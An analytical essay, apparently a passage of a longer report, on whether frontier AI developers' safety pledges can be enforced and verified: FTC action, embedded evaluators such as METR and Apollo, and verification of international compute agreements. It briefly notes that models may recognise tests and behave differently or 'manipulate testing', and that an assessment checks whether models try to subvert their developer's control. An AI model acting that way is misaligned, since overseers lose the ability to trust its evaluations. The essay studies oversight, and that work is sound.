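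Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable. The forecasters expect this promise to have a larger effect. If it applied throughout the period when AI takes over its own development, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly less capable. All these figures depend on one uncertain model of how fast AI will speed up its own development.

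The number of days also doesn't fully capture what the delay achieved. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect its weights and improve the model's alignment. If that work succeeds, the next model will be safer whenever Anthropic releases it.

Some readers doubted that the delay was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have turned to the later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody inside the company would probably expose it if it were using the announcement as cover for racing ahead. Tech Trenches adds that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that the products earning money that season came out as usual, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. The company's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the news, which suggests investors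 didn't expect the delay to cost much, though index funds were due to buy the shares that day.

If the delay was real, it is good evidence that Anthropic will give up some time for safety. It is weaker evidence that the company will keep its pledges, because no specific promise required it to wait. Anthropic chose when to start the delay and will decide when to end it, whereas under the 2023 policy the state of its safeguards would have determined both.

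### What a breach costs

The main consequence for developers that fall short of a pledge has been criticism. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, and that November it carried out the largest share offering on record. xAI published its final framework late and suffered no obvious loss.

Staff sometimes resign, but this has not hurt developers much either. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024, the company closed the team he had co-led, so the harm fell on the research to which OpenAI had promised computing power. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in 2026 damaged the company's image far more, but he objected to the AI race as a whole, not to a particular broken pledge.

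The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could in principle impose a heavier penalty, because it can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice. Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* explains that under President Trump the agency has cut back on cases about what AI products can do. The FTC still pursues companies that make false statements about their products, and a broken pledge would be closer to that kind of case.

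On 30 September 2026, the day after six companies signed the White House accord, the FTC announced that it was investigating AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, called this the first major US regulatory action since that year's incidents. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, revealed two weeks later that the agency had subpoenaed both companies, and CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) also reported this. The agency asked for documents about incidents and safeguards, and for some marketing material, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Investigators could use these to compare what the companies told customers with what they did.

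The agency had published no finding or penalty by 25 October, as Zheng Youde noted in a commentary for the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026). To establish deception, Zheng writes, the agency would have to show that the company misled ordinary consumers about something that could affect their choices. To establish unfairness, it would have to show that the company caused them substantial harm that they couldn't reasonably avoid.

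The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would struggle to punish developers for breaking many of their safety pledges. Someone choosing a chatbot for homework help has probably never heard of the promise to protect model weights, so it would not have affected the choice. The FTC would have a better case against a company that advertised its safety to customers. Vague wording also makes pledges harder to enforce. It is difficult to prove that a company failed to "give priority" to a kind of research, and harder still to prosecute it for missing a goal it had labelled non-binding. If the FTC does start to punish broken pledges, developers may promise less.

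No regulator is known to have penalised a developer for breaking a voluntary safety pledge. The 2026 lawsuits rest on other grounds. Engadget reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 over alleged violations of consumer protection law. Zheng describes a separate suit in San Francisco, in which a non-profit accuses OpenAI of unauthorised access to Hugging Face's systems.

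California's SB 53 fines developers for breaking their frameworks, but a developer can choose which of its promises the fine covers. Anthropic wrote a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* describes this as one submission for the law and a different one "for real". The maximum fine is $1 million, about one eighty-thousandth of what Anthropic raised in its share offering.

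## Which pledges can outsiders verify?

Someone has to show that a developer broke a promise before regulators can fine the developer or customers can leave over it. How hard that is depends mostly on what the developer promised. Outsiders can easily tell whether a company missed a publication date, but they cannot show that it broke a promise to be prudent. Promises to run tests, guard model weights and stop if the risk is too high fall in between, because evidence exists but the developer holds nearly all of it.

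### What it takes to show a breach

Promises to publish something are the easiest to check. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises a "Risk Report" every three to six months on the dangers of the company's models and what it is doing about them. One report was dated February 2026, so any reader could have pointed out a breach if no other had appeared by the end of August. Anthropic published one that month. Old versions of a policy are useful evidence too. Obsolete found the dropped promise about ASL-4 by comparing the 2023 policy with its 2025 successor.

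Some promises to publish are hard to check because the deadline depends on a decision made inside the company. Anthropic promises an analysis within 30 days of "determining" that a model it uses only internally could pose significantly greater risks than any it has already analysed in public. Outsiders can't see when the company reaches that conclusion, so they can't tell when the 30 days begin or whether the company has extended the deadline by putting off its decision.

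To check a promise to run tests, an outsider needs the records or a chance to repeat the tests. In the 2023 White House commitments, for example, developers promised to red-team models for biological and cyber risks. Records would show what the testers tried, when, and on which version of the model. To repeat the tests, outsiders would need a version without the safeguards that make the public product refuse many dangerous requests, because testers want to know what the model could do for somebody who got round those refusals. They would also need people who can judge whether the model's advice on growing a virus would work.

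Outsiders may be unable to verify a pledge from public documents, even when a company publishes a lot. *Review of the CB risk determination* examines Anthropic's assessment of the chemical and biological risks from its Mythos 5.1 model. The reviewers found that the assessment relied largely on subjective evidence, and that Anthropic had not disclosed any assessment by a third party with access to the non-public material. They wanted such an assessment, which does not imply that they suspected Anthropic of skipping tests.

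Developers can help outsiders verify their pledges by cooperating. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the unedited reasoning those models write before answering.

A company's test records are of little use to outsiders if the standard it agreed to meet is secret. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, August 2026) reported that the White House would share the details of its plan for vetting models before release only with a select group of companies. Without those details, even an outsider with a participating company's complete test records couldn't tell whether it had done what it agreed to do.

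Verifying promises about model weights requires access to the company itself. In 2023, the companies that signed the White House commitments agreed to limit access to unreleased weights to people whose jobs require it. To check this, an inspector would compare the list of people who can reach the weights with what those people do, read the access logs, and ask someone who isn't on the list to try to get in. A known theft would reveal a weakness, but a company with no known thefts may still have weak security.

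An outside inspector checking a security pledge would need to know which attackers the company had promised to stop. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security had to withstand. If an inspector then found that a skilled engineer at the company could copy the model weights, the finding would reveal a risk without showing that Anthropic had broken its pledge.

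### When the developer judges the threshold

A promise to halt is even harder to check, because somebody has to decide whether the condition for halting has been met. Anthropic's current policy includes such a promise, which applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

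To show a breach, an outsider would have to establish that the model was highly capable, that Anthropic had clear evidence of its lead, and that its argument for safety was weak. The policy defines "highly capable" to mean either that Anthropic's models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or that AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because AI is automating the research.

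Doubling the rate of progress is a more demanding test than doubling the gain over a given period. In the policy's example, a developer normally triples its computing power and triples the efficiency of its methods over some period, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. At twice the rate, it would fit two such periods into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. Only the company has the data to measure this for models it hasn't released.

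Even with the data, honest observers could disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed this threshold. The company revised it in April 2026 and again in July, and acknowledges that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July version settles one disputed case by specifying that the company has not crossed the threshold if AI tools make research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but other obstacles keep the overall pace steady. When Amodei wrote two months later that AI was advancing drastically faster, his readers couldn't tell whether the pace had doubled.

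Statements of principle can't be checked. The second Dumfries House principle, for example, is that prudence at the frontier is common sense. A company can call itself prudent whether it holds a model back for a year or releases it after a week of testing. Because no conduct clearly contradicts the principle, even an inspector with full access couldn't show a breach.

### How outside assessment works

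An outside assessor can supply some of the missing evidence on tests, security and halting. How much it can supply depends on who chooses and pays the assessor, what it is allowed to see, who can edit or delay its report, and what happens if it finds a problem. The table compares four arrangements on these points.

| | White House accord | External review under Anthropic's policy | METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI's four assessors, November 2026 |
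|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who chooses the assessor** | The company | Anthropic, with its trust's approval | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| **What it may see** | Unspecified | The Risk Report, almost uncut | Nearly everything that Anthropic's own risk staff see | What OpenAI agrees to for each task |
| **Control over the report** | Unspecified, with no duty to publish | Confidential details stay out | No veto, but narrow redactions | Redactions and possible delay |
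| **After a bad finding** | A board committee sees that the company fixes the problem | The chief executive and a senior colleague decide | METR can publish, and Anthropic decides | Assessors can publish within limits, and OpenAI decides |

#### Choosing and paying

The company chooses its assessor in all four cases. The accord doesn't require the government to approve auditors, as the National Law Review points out, so a company could satisfy it with an auditor it hires and pays itself.

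Anthropic's policy on external review has more safeguards. The company consults its board and needs the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board and whose members own no shares in Anthropic. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company or be relatives, partners or housemates of its staff. Their income and reputation should not depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also bars embedded evaluators from owning shares in the company or depending on it financially. METR has said in the past that it takes no payment from developers for evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models.

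OpenAI's arrangements cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, going by the headings of its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. But Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that in many cases the company also approves each member of an assessor's team. That would let OpenAI pick a well-regarded organisation and still keep out the researcher most likely to cause it trouble.

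#### What the assessor may see

Six METR employees at Anthropic have company computers, desks and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models as off limits. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. For similar reasons, METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the embedded team is doing.

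OpenAI gives each assessor access for a particular task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the company's control over them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's own tests capture deception and similar behaviour. METR will make two assessments, on alignment and monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is closer to technical help than an audit.

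Assessors who see only what they ask for can miss a great deal. Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches its team. None of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale, quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

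Time also limits what outsiders can verify. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack that summer had a total of six days at OpenAI. They had so much material to analyze that they gave much of the work to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers.

#### Editing, delay and publication

Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Anthropic then gave METR fairly strong rights. The company can't veto METR's findings, though it can remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may publicly dispute those cuts without revealing what was removed, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological chapter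 of the August Risk Report, needs the company's permission to publish.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is more restrictive. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This would warn readers that something was missing, but wouldn't tell them what the employee said.

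The accord of September 2026 doesn't require companies to publish audits, so the public may have to rely on a company's own statement that it passed.

#### What follows a bad finding

No assessor in the table can stop a training run or a release. The accord's board committee must "ensure any issues identified are remediated" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026), but it need not disclose those issues outside the company. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and how to respond. The board and the trust must also approve when the company's case depends heavily on risks that other developers are already creating.

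An assessor with no formal power can still change a company's account of its risks. METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February Risk Report on the danger of AI automating AI research. It read a draft of the company's internal review and five passages missing from the public report, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR then published a second review, in which it said it expected changes to the public report.

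Anthropic chose to have that review. Its policy requires one only when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the company has cut so much from the public version that readers can't judge the report's conclusions. Anthropic decides whether both conditions apply, although the trust can also request a review. The policy also provides for a third party to check about once a year whether the company followed its procedures, but that check doesn't cover "substantive outcomes". Certification in the chemical industry probably had the same weakness.

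### Did OpenAI deliver employee-like access?

Sam Altman had promised outside evaluators access like an employee's, but they could speak only to approved staff and couldn't read internal messages, limits that would make an employee's job difficult. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, published on thezvi, Mowshowitz praised the choice of evaluators and noted that OpenAI had admitted them voluntarily, but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's promise. OpenAI presented the programme as support for the White House accord, which sets a lower standard.

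That judgement seems right for the programme's first phase, though OpenAI may widen access later. Altman's promise was also specific enough for outsiders to notice the shortfall within a day. They couldn't have if he had promised only to "work with independent experts".

Both companies' arrangements improve on common practice. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often received limited access, information and time. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means.

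### Can a company's chosen auditor be independent?

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Julie Andersen Hill, a specialist in banking law, thinks the comparison fails because embedded evaluators can only investigate and report, while bank examiners can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth or force out managers. She argues that if AI companies choose the evaluators, control what they see and can ignore their conclusions, the result looks much like an internal compliance department. 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026) relays her comments from CNBC.

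Albert Ziegler of the security company XBOW, whose team has tested unreleased models, told CNBC that evaluators have no veto but can point out risks a company had missed, so that it makes an informed decision about them. Hill acknowledges that even bank supervisors, who have an examiner's powers, have failed to prevent major collapses, and that critics often accuse them of growing too close to the banks.

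Executives of audit firms want standards for who may do this work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls for minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent checks on quality, with accreditation where appropriate. She warns that a firm might help design a developer's controls and then audit them. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) also argues for rules, which would protect careful auditors from cheaper, careless ones. Both writers have a commercial interest in such rules. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits, and accreditation would probably help it take business from research groups such as METR.

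Good evidence supports their concern about who chooses and pays the auditor, though. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in a two-year experiment, published in 2013, with several hundred factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally hired their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories they audited then reduced their pollution.

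AI companies could copy part of this by paying into a common fund and letting a third party assign the assessors. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, because few organisations can assess a frontier model and many of them have already worked with the companies. Apollo, for instance, had done several joint studies with OpenAI. A second team could still repeat a sample of the first team's tests, as the back-checkers did in Gujarat.

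Governments could also do the assessing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that, because there are only about five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than assessment by a new private industry. But it describes a proposed framework in which the government's evaluator could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed a deadline. Governments also aren't neutral towards these companies, and a government assessor might come under pressure during another dispute like the one between the US government and Anthropic in February 2026.

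Outside verification requires both independence and access, and the current arrangements do better on access. METR can publish without a veto, which makes it considerably more independent than the accord requires an auditor to be. But Anthropic invited METR in and could presumably decline to renew the invitation. Amodei has proposed requiring embedded evaluators by law, which would remove that choice.

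### What governments could check about one another

Suppose the United States and China agreed that neither would allow a training run above a certain size. Each would want to check the other's compliance but could not rely on an assessor the other had chosen. Their best evidence would be physical. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and few factories can make them. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. The chips sit in data centres that use as much electricity as a town and that satellites can photograph.

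In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Wasil and colleagues divide ten methods into three groups:

- Some need little or no cooperation from the country under suspicion. These are satellite and other remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers.
- Others need its permission, such as inspections of data centres, chip factories and developers.
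- The rest depend on the chips, which could report their location or what they are being used for.

Satellite images can show where a data centre is, but not whether its chips are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. Inspectors could learn more by comparing the chip-hours available with those in the operator's records. A centre with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the records account for 60 million, the remaining 12 million would be enough to run about 16,700 chips all month. The operator would have to show that the chips were idle for those hours or explain what they were doing.

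Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check the records in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a trace of the model it was working on. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to show that the traces matched its declared training runs. If a cheat used a fraction f of the chips for a secret run and inspectors examined n of them, the chance of finding at least one would be

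1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips were used for a prohibited training run, inspecting a random sample of 300 would detect the run about 95% of the time, however large the data centre. This assumes that nobody has tampered with the traces and that the inspectors know about all the chips. A government could defeat the method with a hidden data centre, which is why Shavit also wanted to track chips from the factory.

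Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent approaches to verification in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), including security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes for whistleblowers. Anyone trying to cheat would have to defeat several at once. But much of the technology either doesn't exist yet or hasn't been tested against a determined opponent, so if the two governments signed such an agreement now, they couldn't verify compliance next month.

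Monitoring built into chips is also politically difficult. In July 2025, Chinese officials summoned Nvidia to explain whether chips it sold in China contained back doors, and the company denied that they did. A government worried about back doors might be reluctant to accept chips that report to foreign inspectors. Inspectors inside a data centre might steal a developer's methods, and a country won't keep allowing inspections it considers spying.

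Some activities would escape all these verification methods. Researchers can think of a better training method without using many chips, and a thief can copy a model's weights onto ordinary storage drives. Limits on computing power also weaken as training methods improve. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving roughly every eight months. At that rate, a training run just over the limit would need an eighth as much computing power two years later, so the treaty would have to lower its limit to catch it.

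Incident reports are harder to verify than chips. Amodei mentions that the White House took steps in September 2026 to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it would not show either government which incidents the other had failed to report.

### How a country could leave

A country can also comply for years and then withdraw. The Paris Agreement requires one year's notice, and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months. In 2003, North Korea announced that it was leaving the nuclear treaty, and it tested a bomb in 2006.

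A similar exit from an AI agreement could be much faster, because a country that leaves keeps its data centres and can start training as soon as the inspectors go. Requiring a year's notice helps only if the country complies. One proposed remedy is a chip that stops working unless somebody renews its licence, so a country that left would eventually lose the use of its hardware. But the country would have to trust the licence issuer not to disable chips that its hospitals and banks rely on during an unrelated dispute. Another remedy is to keep enough verification in place for other countries to notice preparations to leave, and for them to agree beforehand how to respond.

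### Why ozone and carbon are easier

The Montreal Protocol dealt with a small number of chemicals from a small number of factories. Each government reports how much of each chemical the country made, imported and exported, and a country's consumption is roughly

production + imports − exports

A country that makes 100 tonnes of a chemical, imports 20 and exports 30 has consumed 90. Outsiders can compare its exports with what its customers say they imported. Atmospheric measurements provide a second check, which no government controls and which doesn't depend on anyone admitting a violation, though detection can take several years. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although reported production was close to zero. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. The authorities there acted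 against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell.

Carbon dioxide comes from far more sources. Governments estimate most of it by multiplying an activity, such as burning a tonne of coal, by a standard amount of emissions, so the estimates depend on accurate national statistics. In 2015, China raised its earlier coal consumption figures by as much as 17% for some years. Under the Paris Agreement, international experts review each country's reports and can question the methods, but they aren't allowed to judge whether its target is ambitious enough. Satellites can detect large methane leaks and the plumes of big power stations, but they can't yet replace a national inventory.

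Both systems measure a quantity that means the same thing everywhere. A tonne of CFC-11 does the same damage whoever released it and whatever they intended. But two AI models trained with equal computing power can have very different abilities, and one model can become more dangerous when somebody gives it better tools or prompts. If a model fails a test, this shows only that the testers couldn't get it to succeed. The model may also recognise the test and behave differently. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that AI may become increasingly able to "detect and manipulate testing".

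A company's intent is even harder to verify. Inspectors can establish that a data centre stood idle for six weeks, but not whether the company was making its next model safer or waiting for new chips. It's therefore better for an agreement between governments to limit things inspectors can count, such as computing power, even if that is only a rough guide to danger.

### Which promises become worth keeping

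In the earlier example, restraint was worthwhile when b + pR ≥ c, where p is the chance that outsiders can see the restraint. With b = 4, R = 8 and c = 10, p had to be at least 0.75.

An assessor raises p only if it finds out what the developer did, can publish it, and readers believe it. If each has a 90% chance, p is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, and the developer still doesn't pay for the safeguard. At 95% each, p is about 0.86 and the developer pays. Good access is therefore not enough if the developer can cut the report heavily or the public thinks the assessor works for the company.

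Promises also differ in cost. The figures below are invented, with b and R unchanged.

| Promise | Cost c | p needed | p from public documents | p with a good assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a report | 6 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Run thorough tests | 9 | 0.625 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Guard the weights | 11 | 0.875 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Halt a dangerous model | 30 | Impossible | 0.1 | 0.5 |

If outsiders can see only public documents, the developer publishes its report and neglects its other pledges. A good assessor also makes thorough testing worthwhile. Guarding the weights would be worthwhile only with an even better assessor or a larger reward. No assessor could make the halt worthwhile, because even at p = 1 the developer would get back only 12 of the 30 it spent. A developer that expected close inspection might therefore refuse to promise a halt.

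Verification could still help by lowering the cost. Suppose 20 of the 30 comes from business the developer would lose to rivals that carried on. If all developers halt together and each can see that the others have stopped, the cost falls to 10 and a p of 0.75 is enough again. For this promise, evidence about rivals matters as much as evidence about the developer.
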